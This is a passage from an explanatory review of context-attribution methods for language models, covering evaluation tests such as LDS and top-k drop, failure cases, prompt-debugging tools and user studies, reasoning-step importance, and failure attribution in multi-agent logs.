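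At OpenAI, the restriction mainly affects reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A contributor to the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* states that none of these models has returned log-probabilities since o1-preview. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 seem to be exceptions when reasoning is switched off. In January 2026 a developer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both then returned log-probabilities, unless the output had to follow a fixed data format.

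Google restricted access to log-probabilities from its Gemini models within about a year of adding it. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that the Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, would return log-probabilities for each chosen token and its top alternatives. Developers later complained in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had stopped working overnight for preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the developer J_Kvt found that neither model returned log-probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. According to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, Google's newer programming interface also lacks the settings to request them. These reports do not show what even newer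 models return or what other companies, such as Anthropic, offer.

ContextCite needs the probability of the original response after part of the context is removed, which even an interface that returns log-probabilities may not provide. The kind of interface Dong describes returns probabilities for the newly generated text and a few alternatives at each step. If deleting a sentence changes the first word the model generates, the original word may not be among those alternatives, and the probabilities for later words depend on different preceding text. For this reason, the log-probability version of MExGen assumes access to the model's scores for its whole vocabulary. Pan and colleagues ran their method through commercial APIs, but those APIs served open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

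An ordinary user of a leading closed model is therefore mostly limited to comparing texts, either with a tool like MExGen or by deleting a passage by hand and generating the answer again. The user can also run the same prompt and response through an open model and compute the scores there. That makes every method available, but the scores explain why the open model would have written the response, and the closed model may have used the context differently.

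## How far can the scores be trusted?

If a contributive attribution is accurate, removing a high-scoring sentence should make the model much less likely to write the same response. Researchers can test this by running the model again, even if they don't know how it works inside. Both of the usual tests can miss errors that matter to a person editing a prompt.

### Two tests based on removal

The top-*k* log-probability drop measures how far the log-probability of the response falls when the analyst removes the *k* highest-scoring units:

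$$\text{Drop}_k = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C_{-k}, Q)$$

Here *C*₋ₖ is the context without those units. If removing the top three sentences lowers the probability of the response from 0.50 to 0.05, the drop is log(0.50/0.05), or 2.30. When two methods score the same response, the one with the larger drop identifies the more influential sentences. Drops for different responses are harder to compare, because the log-probability of a long response can fall further.

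The linear datamodeling score (LDS) takes all the units into account, including those with low scores. The analyst removes *m* random sets of units and predicts the effect of each ablation by adding up the scores of the units that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities of the response:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{p(R \mid C_{v_i}, Q)\big\}_{i=1}^{m},\; \big\{\textstyle\sum_j s_j v_{ij}\big\}_{i=1}^{m}\Big)$$

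In this formula, *s*ⱼ is the score of unit *j*, and *v*ᵢⱼ is 1 if ablation *i* keeps that unit and 0 if it removes it. *C* with the subscript *v*ᵢ is the context that remains, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when they have opposite orders. Suppose sentences A, B and C have scores of 3, 2 and 0, and three ablations keep only A; B and C; and A and B. The predictions are then 3, 2 and 5. If the actual probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9, the order matches and the LDS is 1. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the LDS is 0.5.

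### ContextCite and simpler methods

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used both tests to compare ContextCite with leave-one-out, average attention, gradient norm and semantic similarity. Semantic similarity scores each input sentence by how close its meaning is to the response's, using a separate embedding model instead of the language model. They took up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA, HotpotQA (whose questions require information from several documents) and CNN DailyMail (summarizing news articles). Two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, wrote the responses. The researchers scored each sentence of a response separately and averaged the results.

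With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or outperformed the other methods on all three datasets and with both models. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a good result on one model doesn't guarantee a good result on another. In a further comparison, ContextCite found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, especially when the number of ablations was small. ContextCite's LDS was lower when the units were words instead of sentences.

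Part of ContextCite's advantage on the LDS comes from the test itself, because the method fits its scores to the effects of random ablations and the LDS measures how well scores predict the effects of random ablations. Leave-one-out has a similar advantage on the top-*k* drop. When *k* is 1, no method can beat it, because it tests the removal of each sentence and selects the one with the largest effect.

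Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) found in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that the two tests can favor different methods on the same model. They compared ContextCite with methods including AttriBoT, an approximation of leave-one-out that takes less compute. On Qwen3-8B, AttriBoT had much larger top-1 drops than ContextCite on all three datasets, for example 99.75 against 61.66 on TyDi QA. ContextCite had the higher LDS on all three, though the difference on TyDi QA was only 0.96 to 0.94. The top-1 drop is therefore more relevant for a developer who wants to remove the single most influential sentence, while the LDS is more relevant to predicting the effect of larger cuts.

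### When two sentences state the same fact

Suppose a contract gives the payment deadline in both its summary and its main text, and a model answers a question about the deadline. The answer has these probabilities:

| Sentences in the context | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 |
| Either one alone | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.92 |

Removing either of the two sentences lowers the answer's log-probability by log(0.92/0.90), or 0.02. Removing both lowers it by log(0.92/0.02), or 3.83. Leave-one-out removes only one sentence at a time, so it gives each a score of 0.02 and fails to identify the source of the answer. The Shapley value averages each sentence's contribution over the possible orders of adding the sentences to the context. A sentence adds 3.81 when it comes first and 0.02 when it comes second, so each gets a score of about 1.91.

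The top-*k* drop can give the wrong method the higher score here. If the context also contains a heading whose removal always lowers the log-probability by 0.05, leave-one-out ranks the heading first, while Shapley values rank the two deadline sentences above it. With *k* = 1, leave-one-out scores higher, with a drop of 0.05 against 0.02 for Shapley values. With *k* = 2, leave-one-out removes the heading and one deadline sentence, for a drop of 0.07, while the Shapley ranking removes both deadline sentences, for a drop of 3.83. The test should therefore use several values of *k*.

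A user might correct the deadline in only one of the two sentences, see the same answer again and wrongly conclude that the passage was irrelevant. Shapley values would identify both sentences as relevant, but would not show that the user needs to change both at once.

### When the model already knows the answer

A second copy of a fact can also be in the model's weights, where editing the prompt can't remove it. A passage that supports the answer may then get a low score, as in the example of the moon's diameter.

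To study this effect, Trinh and colleagues controlled what the models knew. They took 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and gave each one a context of six relevant passages. Three passages came from documents that they later used to train the models further, and three came from documents that they kept out of this training. The original model could find the facts from the first three passages in its context, while the further-trained model had them in both its context and its weights. When the context was removed, the further-trained model had only its weights to draw on. Without any context, the extra training raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 42.2% to 76.6% and that of Qwen3-8B from 53.8% to 96.8%, so the models had clearly learned something relevant.

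The experiment covered these two models and Qwen3-32B, with four attribution methods: ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the highest-scoring parts. It scores a part both by removing it from the full context and by presenting it alone. In the contract example, presenting either deadline sentence alone would raise the log-probability by 3.81, so TracLLM would detect both.

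Trinh and colleagues measured whether the model chose the right answer, instead of how probable its original response was. On the original models, they calculated the sufficiency and necessity of the *k* highest-scoring passages from the model's accuracy:

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\text{Acc}(\text{top } k \text{ only}) - \text{Acc}(\text{no context})}{\text{Acc}(\text{full context}) - \text{Acc}(\text{no context})}$$

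$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\text{Acc}(\text{full context}) - \text{Acc}(\text{top } k \text{ removed})}{\text{Acc}(\text{full context}) - \text{Acc}(\text{no context})}$$

Suppose accuracy is 40% without context and 80% with the full context. If the top passages alone give 70%, their sufficiency is 0.75. If accuracy is still 75% after they are removed, their necessity is only 0.125, because the other passages largely replace them.

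The third measure, ranking consistency, compares how a method ranks the same passages for the original model and for the further-trained one. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the ranking. The results for Qwen3-32B, with the top three of the six passages, were as follows:

| Method | Sufficiency | Necessity | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
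| TokenShapley | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

TracLLM's top three passages alone gave the model the whole benefit of the context, yet removing them took away less than half of that benefit. The pattern from the contract example thus appears in real text too, although a context made up entirely of relevant passages probably contains more repetition than most. TracLLM had the best combination of sufficiency and necessity in seven of nine cases (three models, each with three values of *k*). The figures for Llama 3 8B mostly change in steps of about an eighth, so small differences between methods on that model mean little.

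Ranking consistency was low throughout, between 0.34 and 0.56. Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure of the methods, because whether a passage supports the answer doesn't depend on whether the model already knows the fact. But that standard comes close to corroborative attribution. Under the contributive definition, a passage should get a lower score if the model has stopped depending on it, so some of the changes in ranking may be accurate. Either way, the score depends on what the model knows as well as on the passage, so it can change when a provider updates the model, even if the prompt and the answer stay the same.

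Finally, Trinh and colleagues tested whether the scores could distinguish passages the model had seen in its extra training from those it had not. None of the methods labels passages this way, so the researchers added rules to convert scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for example, a passage with more than an equal share of the total score counted as information from the context, and any other passage counted as in-weight knowledge. The best accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing, and changing the cutoff did not help on the two 8B models. The test is somewhat indirect, because the labels record where each passage came from, which may differ from what caused a particular answer. Still, it does not support the idea that a user can tell from these scores whether an answer came from the document or from training.

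### Influence that passes through earlier text

A passage can also get a low score because its influence reached the statement through an earlier sentence of the response, which many methods hold fixed. Walker and Ewetz propose a remedy called Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE). It applies an existing attribution method to every generated sentence and scores the influence of both the prompt and the earlier generated sentences. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. These values form a matrix *W* of direct influences. To include indirect influence, CAGE multiplies the values along each path through the earlier text and adds up the paths:

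$$T = W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots = W(I - W)^{-1}$$

The term *W*² covers paths through one intermediate sentence, *W*³ covers paths through two, and so on. *I* is the identity matrix.

In an invented example, document sentence A accounts for 0.8 of the first generated sentence and document sentence B for 0.2. The second generated sentence gets 0.1 of its influence directly from A, 0.3 directly from B and 0.6 from the first generated sentence. If only direct influence is counted, B looks three times as important as A. When indirect influence is added, A's total is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and B's is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, so A is more important.

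Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model). One test used multi-step arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. It measured how many of the relevant sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. With simple sentence ablation on Qwen 3 4B, it rose from 0.19 to 0.44. In all 80 comparisons reported for three datasets, removing the sentences that scored highest with CAGE reduced the probability of the output more than removing those that scored highest without it, although the average gains were only 11% to 16%.

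CAGE only partly solves the problem. Even its best result on the arithmetic problems left more than a third of the relevant sentences outside the target range. It also sets negative scores to zero, which removes information about passages that made a statement less likely. Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with ContextCite or similar methods, so their results don't show which is more faithful on a long chain of reasoning.

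### Rewording and disagreement

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning may change which passages score highest, but there is little direct evidence on this. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) comes closest. It tests a trained detector that scores how much each user message in a conversation contributed to an unsafe reply. When the researchers paraphrased the user messages and left the model's replies alone, the average rank correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.419, though the rate of false alarms barely changed. The detector works differently from ContextCite or gradient methods, so their scores could be more or less stable.

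The model may also respond differently to the new wording. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews studies in which paraphrasing changed models' answers to political questionnaires, sometimes from one side to the other. When the model's response changes like this, faithful attribution scores should change too. An analyst therefore has to check that the effects of ablation stayed the same before blaming the method for unstable scores.

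Different methods also give different rankings for the same prompt. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four benchmarks. The median rank correlations between methods that people treat as interchangeable were below 0.5. But many of these methods, such as gradients and Kernel SHAP, measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only between methods that explain the same model output and represent missing information in the same way.

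Some of the disagreement comes from biases in the methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested whether six methods systematically favor particular words or positions in the text. It used classifiers from the BERT family, an older type of language model, and its tests included sequences of periods and commas, which have no meaning to justify a preference. The study attributes such biases to the method, the type of model and the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Its results may not carry over to models that generate text, but they are a reason not to trust a method merely because its highlights look consistent from one prompt to the next.

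*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also describes a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of desirable properties at once. One of these is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the actual change in the model's output between the baseline and the real input. Integrated gradients has this property in theory, but Nguyen found that it can fail in practice. He tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks can change abruptly along the path from the baseline to the real input, and gradients don't capture this jump. Even with 200 steps along the path, the typical gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change was 47%. Holding the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced the gap to 17%.

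### Treating a score as a hint

The scores are still of some use despite these faults. In Nguyen's removal tests on the same mixture-of-experts model, rankings from integrated gradients beat random rankings for 91% of the generated tokens. In the reverse test, which starts with an empty prompt and restores the highest-scoring tokens first, the rankings beat random ones for 78%. The size of the gap was only weakly related to how well a ranking performed. Beating a random order is an easy test to pass, but a person looking for the cause of an error in a long document may need only a short list of places to look.

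The user can then edit a suspected passage and generate the answer again. Suppose a context has 100 sentences and the cause of an error is among the five with the highest scores. Checking those five one at a time takes at most five runs, compared with up to 100 without the scores. Because the model rewrites the whole response, the new answer also reflects influence that passed through earlier sentences of the response. If the model samples its tokens at random, the user should run each version a few times.

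Low scores need different checks, depending on the suspected reason:

| Possible reason for a low score | Edit to try | Result that fits this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other passages contain the same fact | Remove all of them together | The answer changes |
| The model knows the fact from training | Remove the whole context | The answer stays the same |
| The influence passes through earlier sentences | Remove the passage and regenerate the full response | The answer changes |

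High scores can mislead as well. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied nonsensical prompts that an algorithm had optimized to produce a particular sentence. In six models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, they found tokens that they could not delete without changing the output but could replace with unrelated tokens. The output depended on having a token in that position, but the token's content hardly mattered. They saw similar effects in some ordinary prompts. A user who wants to know whether a passage's content matters should therefore also replace it, for example by changing the figure in a sentence instead of deleting the sentence.

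Treating scores as hints is reasonable only if someone runs these checks. Trinh and colleagues point to SelfCite, which trains models to cite their sources using a reward based on the effects of removing context. No person checks each score in such a system, so a model could get little reward for citing a passage that supports the answer because the model could already state the fact without it. Even when a person is present, a wrong hint wastes time, and the person may never check a passage with a misleadingly low score.

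### Small models and frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. The main ContextCite tests and the CAGE tests used models with up to 8 billion parameters, and Trinh and colleagues used models with up to 32 billion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran a more limited test on Llama-3-70B, with two datasets, fewer competing methods and only 32 ablations. ContextCite again did better than the alternatives. This suggests that the method still works at that size, but Llama-3-70B dates from 2024 and is far less capable than the leading models of 2026.

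None of these evaluations included a current frontier model, one of the most capable available. Outside researchers can't easily run the same tests on closed models whose owners withhold log-probabilities and weights, though the owners could. Testing an open model can't replace testing a closed one.

Results may well be worse on frontier models. In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, ContextCite's LDS was lower on Qwen3-32B than on Qwen3-8B for all three datasets. It fell from 0.96 to 0.90 on TyDi QA, from 0.87 to 0.77 on HotpotQA and from 0.94 to 0.85 on CNN DailyMail. Two models from one family cannot establish a trend, but a more capable model probably knows more of what a user's documents contain, which would give more supporting passages a low score. Models that reason at length before answering also generate more text between the prompt and the final statement, so more of the prompt's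 influence is likely to be indirect.

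## Does it help find the cause of a bad output?

Most people who get a bad answer from a language model reword the prompt and try again. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of this habit. According to *An Empirical Categorization of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024), the study showed that people who lack AI expertise or prompt opportunistically are largely inefficient at getting a model to do their task.

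Other studies from the same period suggest some reasons. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) observed 16 people who asked an AI assistant for help with software. Some did not seem to realize that the wording of a prompt affects the quality of the answer, and one thought the assistant worked like a search engine. Only two broke their task into steps and got the output they wanted. Participants thought prompting guidelines were unnecessary because they found it faster to keep revising their own prompts. A designer in *Promptor* (2023) often had to try several prompts before one worked, and found that the same prompt could give different results on different runs, which makes it hard to tell whether an edit helped.

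Although newer models probably cope better with clumsy prompts, a prompt may now contain a long document, a dozen examples and pages of instructions. Users can't tell from a wrong answer alone which of these to change, and attribution scores could help them narrow the search.

### Debugging a prompt with a heatmap

Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, present a tool from Google that adds attribution to the usual trial and error. A developer uses it as follows:

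1. Enter a prompt and let the model answer.
2. Click on the word or sentence of the answer that needs explaining.
3. Look at a heatmap over all the preceding text, in which darker passages have higher scores.
4. Edit the prompt. The tool then generates a new answer, and the developer can inspect the new scores.

The tool uses gradient scores because they are fast enough for interactive work. It adds up the scores of the tokens in each word, sentence or paragraph, because thousands of separately colored word fragments are hard to interpret. A long paragraph can get a high total just because it has many tokens, although Tenney and colleagues found in informal use that this was not a major problem. A developer can also type a different answer and see which parts of the prompt would favor it. Tenney and colleagues call the scores useful heuristics, but acknowledge that most methods of this kind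 do not causally predict what the model will do.

In the main example, a developer is building a feature that recommends dishes to restaurant customers. The prompt contains three worked examples, each with a customer's tastes, a dish, a short analysis and a recommendation. The developer tests it on a customer who likes cheese but can't eat eggs, with quiche Lorraine as the dish. The model's output mentions that the quiche contains eggs but still recommends it to the customer.

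The developer clicks on this recommendation. One of the darkest passages in the heatmap is the analysis in the second example, where a customer who dislikes onions is considering onion soup. The analysis correctly warns that the soup contains onions, but the line below it reads "You have to try it." The developer realizes this line is probably a copying error, corrects it and reruns the test.

The dark line was correct, but the next line contained the mistake. The heatmap led the developer to the right example, but the developer still had to read it and notice the contradiction. With three short examples, a careful reader could have found the mistake without the heatmap. The heatmap would presumably help more in a prompt with fifty examples.

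In another of their examples, a plausible repair fails. The developer gives the model a math word problem from the GSM8K dataset, along with worked solutions that annotate each calculation. The model sets up the problem with the right numbers but gets the wrong result. In the heatmap, the scores are spread evenly over all the earlier answers, so the developer suspects that the annotations are distracting the model and removes them. The scores then concentrate on the numbers that the calculation needs, as the developer had hoped, but the result is still wrong. The developer concludes that the model is bad at arithmetic and may need a calculation tool. No heatmap over the prompt could have shown this directly, because the fault was in the model's ability.

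The people who built the tool wrote these case studies. The studies use small Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and include no controlled comparison with developers who worked without the heatmap. They illustrate how someone might use attribution for debugging, but they don't establish that it helps people find more errors or find them faster.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) offers broader evidence that high-scoring tokens are linked to errors. On average, masking about two of the highest-scoring input tokens was enough to turn the model's prediction away from the wrong token. The study suggests that practitioners could use these scores to decide which part of a prompt to refine, but it doesn't test this with people. Avoiding one wrong token doesn't guarantee a right answer, and masking a word is a cruder change than rewriting the instruction that contains it.

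### What users say about the explanations

Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CafGa*, asked people to use an attribution tool. CafGa lets users choose the input units by hand, for example by separating one phrase from the rest of a sentence. It works with closed models because it needs only generated text. For each altered input, it requests ten responses and calculates the proportion that meet a condition set by the user, such as containing the word "no". It then estimates Shapley values from these proportions.

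In a worked example, GPT-4o-mini correctly decides not to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who won't eat raw meat. Sentence-level scores pick out the two relevant sentences, but a developer wants to know whether the model also used the fact that tartare is the only dish. After the developer splits the sentences into phrases, the phrase about the "signature and only dish" gets a high score. The explanation's fidelity, which CafGa measures by removing and restoring the highest-scoring units, rises from 0.77 to 0.96. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is somewhat circular, because both the explanation and its test rely on removing text.

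Ten people took part in the main study, six with experience in machine learning and four without. Each created explanations for five kinds of task: answering questions about a short text, judging the sentiment of a review, debugging a prompt with faulty examples, combining several facts, and understanding a long article. They then rated the tool from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | With experience | Without experience |
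|---|---|---|
| The system is easy to use | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| The system is helpful in understanding the language model | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| I would like to use this system frequently | 4.0 | 3.3 |

The participants without experience gave the tool its highest rating for helpfulness, even though they found it hard to use and were not keen to use it often.

Boyle and colleagues then showed sets of three explanations to four machine learning experts and asked which was the most helpful. The experts chose the explanations that participants had made with CafGa 64% of the time, those from MExGen 28%, and those from PartitionSHAP, another automatic method, 8%. On the faulty prompts, the task closest to debugging, they split their choices evenly between CafGa and PartitionSHAP. These percentages are very uncertain because there were only four experts and ten sets of explanations in total.

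All of these results concern perceived usefulness. The study did not measure whether participants found or corrected the errors in the faulty prompts, and nobody did the tasks without attributions. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) has the same limitation. Its participants looked at six examples of attribution for code generation and code summarization and rated how much the highlighting helped them understand the output.

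Such ratings are a poor substitute for measuring success. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), a controlled experiment on a different kind of debugging help, compared ordinary Python error messages with versions rewritten by a language model. Participants rated the rewritten messages as more readable and less mentally demanding, but these ratings did not match the objective outcomes. Highlighted prompts could easily produce the same mismatch.

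### Tracing gender choices in translation

English nouns such as "consumer" and "writer" don't specify gender, but their German translations usually have to be masculine or feminine. A model's choice of gender can be wrong or unjustified, which is easy to see but hard to explain. *What Triggers my Model?* (Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems, 2025) used contrastive attribution to find the English words that influence this choice.

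The study used OPUS-MT, a small open translation model, to translate into German 60 English sentences in which one person's gender was ambiguous. Each translation was paired with a second version that gave the person the opposite gender. The study then computed how much each English word favored the original over the alternative at the first word where the two differed, such as *der* and *die*. In a sentence about a scotch maker trying to engage with a consumer, the highest-scoring words for the gender of "consumer" were "scotch" (0.079), "maker" (0.075) and "engage" (0.052).

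The model chose the masculine form in 88.3% of the sentences. In an earlier study, 20 people annotated each of the same sentences, and in a third of them the majority perceived the person as female. The annotators also marked the words that affected their impression, which let Hackenbuchner and colleagues compare people with the model. For each sentence, the researchers selected the top-scoring words that together made up 20% of the total attribution. At least one annotator had marked 83% of these words, and at least two had marked 68%.

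The 83% overlap is less impressive than it looks, because twenty people can together mark a large part of a sentence of only about 20 words. Randomly chosen words might also overlap a good deal, but the study gives no figure for them. When Hackenbuchner and colleagues selected enough words to make up half of the total attribution instead of a fifth, the overlap was still 75%, which suggests that the annotators had marked many low-scoring words too.

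The model's top words were mostly one or two grammatical links away from the noun in question, while the annotators most often marked words three links away. Nouns and verbs made up about 60% of the model's top words, while the annotators marked more proper nouns and adjectives.

Agreement with people is evidence that an explanation is plausible, and Hackenbuchner and colleagues do not claim that their explanations are faithful. They left the ambiguous noun out of the comparison to study its context, although the noun may well be the strongest influence on the choice of gender. They also did not change the trigger words to see whether the gender changed. If the model defaults to masculine forms because they are more common in its training data, deleting "scotch" may not change the gender.

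### The missing controlled comparison

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people with attributions repair prompts better than people without them. The same is true of a related test, in which people would predict how a model will respond to an edited prompt. Either experiment could provide the kind of evidence Orgad and colleagues ask for.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could plant known errors in a set of prompts, randomly assign participants to work with or without a heatmap, and record how many errors they fix, how long they take and whether their fixes make other answers worse. Some participants should see random highlights, because any highlighting may make people read a prompt more carefully. Others should be able to ask the model what went wrong, since many people would do this in practice.

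### Errors in a model's own reasoning

The cause of a bad answer is often outside the user's prompt. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and one mistaken step can make the answer wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced the term "thought attribution" for scoring these steps by their influence on the answer.

AT2, a method based on attention weights, was tested on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. One dataset required reasoning about a text, and the other asked for opinions on global issues. AT2 predicted the effects of removing thoughts better than average attention or gradient scores did, and about as well as ContextCite's procedure with a large number of ablations.

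These tests show that AT2 can identify which thoughts the final response depends on. But the response often condenses those thoughts, so the highest-scoring sentence may be one that already states the conclusion. A person looking for an error needs to know where the reasoning first went wrong, which may have been much earlier.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, address this problem by regenerating the reasoning instead of holding it fixed. To measure the importance of a sentence, they let the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. From the first set, they keep only continuations that begin with a sentence of a different meaning. They then compare the final answers with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

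$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ replaced}) \;\|\; p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ kept})\big)$$

Suppose there are two possible answers, and 80% of continuations reach the correct one if the model writes the sentence but only 30% do if it writes something else. The sentence's importance is then 0.3 log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. This number includes the sentence's indirect influence because the model rewrites everything that follows.

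Bogdan and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem that asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts with a shortcut: five base-16 digits with four binary digits each make 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the answer is 19. Between sentences 6 and 12, the share of continuations that reach the correct answer steadily declines. In sentence 13, the model sets out a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the share rises sharply. It then computes 419,430, finds that this has 19 binary digits, points out the conflict with its earlier answer and resolves it.

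A simpler method is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. This misses the importance of sentence 13, because the model has only started on a better plan at that point.

The same difference appeared in the full sample of 20 reasoning traces (the texts a model writes as it reasons), half of them correct, from ten difficult math problems. Sentences that performed calculations seemed most important with interruption, but with regeneration the most important were usually sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step. A developer who checks only the calculations in a wrong solution may therefore miss the decision that led to them.

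This method takes a lot of computation. The average trace had 144 sentences, so running 100 continuations from each sentence would take about 14,400 runs, although Bogdan and colleagues skipped the sentences after the model had settled on an answer. Measuring the share of correct continuations also requires knowing the correct answer, which someone debugging a test set has but an ordinary user usually doesn't.

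A different method gives the importance scores some support. Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence and measured the effect on later ones. The rank correlation between the two methods averaged only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial because blocking attention measures direct influence, while the regeneration used for the importance scores measures total influence. They call their work preliminary and note that it does not fully handle cases where any one of several sentences would have produced the same result. They also released an interface that draws a trace as a network of linked sentences, which could help with debugging, but they report no user tests.

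### Failing steps in an agent's run

An agent is a system in which a language model takes actions, such as searching the web or running code, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Some systems divide the work among several agents. When one of them fails, the developer has to search a log of everything the agents wrote and did.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *DeFA*, in which a system had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table that placed *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking. At step 16, another agent left it out of the top ten and included the next film instead. This led the last step, step 19, to give the answer as five films instead of six, so step 16 is the one to fix.

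Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the step to look for as the decisive error. A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and letting the run continue correctly from there, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t} = 1} t$$

Here Δ is 1 if correcting agent *i*'s action at step *t* would have made the run succeed, and 0 otherwise. This definition resembles ablation, but the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested do not remove or replace anything. They give the log to a language model and ask for its judgment. The results therefore show how well a model can diagnose a failure by reading the log, and provide little evidence about the attribution scores discussed so far.

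Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours finding the decisive errors, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations before discussing them. The researchers then tested three ways of using GPT-4o as a judge: giving it the whole log at once, giving it one step at a time until it flagged a mistake, or repeatedly asking it which half of the log contained the error.

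Reading the whole log was best for naming the responsible agent, averaging 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step was best for finding the exact step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. Accuracy was higher when the judge knew the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, reading step by step found 15.3% of the errors in the shorter, automatically generated logs, worse than the 19.1% expected from guessing. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

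The judgments were more useful taken together. For one carefully designed system of several agents, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. A developer could therefore learn which component to improve from many diagnoses, even though each is unreliable on its own.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) asked models directly for the failing step and found that larger models were not consistently better at identifying it. More structured methods have done better. *FALAT* (2026), which follows the dependencies between steps, found the exact step in 46.0% of the automatically generated logs and 29.1% of the longer logs. The best model without this structure, Claude Sonnet 4, found it in 38.8% and 18.9%.

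DeFA also uses dependencies. A language model first links steps that pass information to one another, such as a search result and the calculation that uses it. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where their information came from, and checks whether later steps repeated or corrected the error. Finally, it compares the candidates and chooses the decisive one. Deng and colleagues tested DeFA and several other methods on Who&When with three models from 2026: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The ranges below cover all three models.

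| Method | Responsible agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62–63% | 15–18% | 61–73% |
| Step by step | 41–47% | 22–27% | 59–61% |
| Repeated halving | 55–64% | 32–38% | 61–65% |
| DeFA | 69–72% | 49–53% | 69–72% |

DeFA found the exact step about three times as often as a single reading of the whole log. Its advantage was much smaller for a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro the single reading came within three steps more often than DeFA did. The right-hand column makes every method look more accurate than it is, because the automatically generated logs have at most ten steps, and a margin of three on each side covers most of a log that short.

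Accuracy is higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's 12,326 failed runs were made by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping only those in which the error changed the outcome, so the location of each error is certain. On 300 of the text-based runs, DeFA found the exact step in 76% to 80% of cases, compared with 68% to 72% for a single reading of the log.

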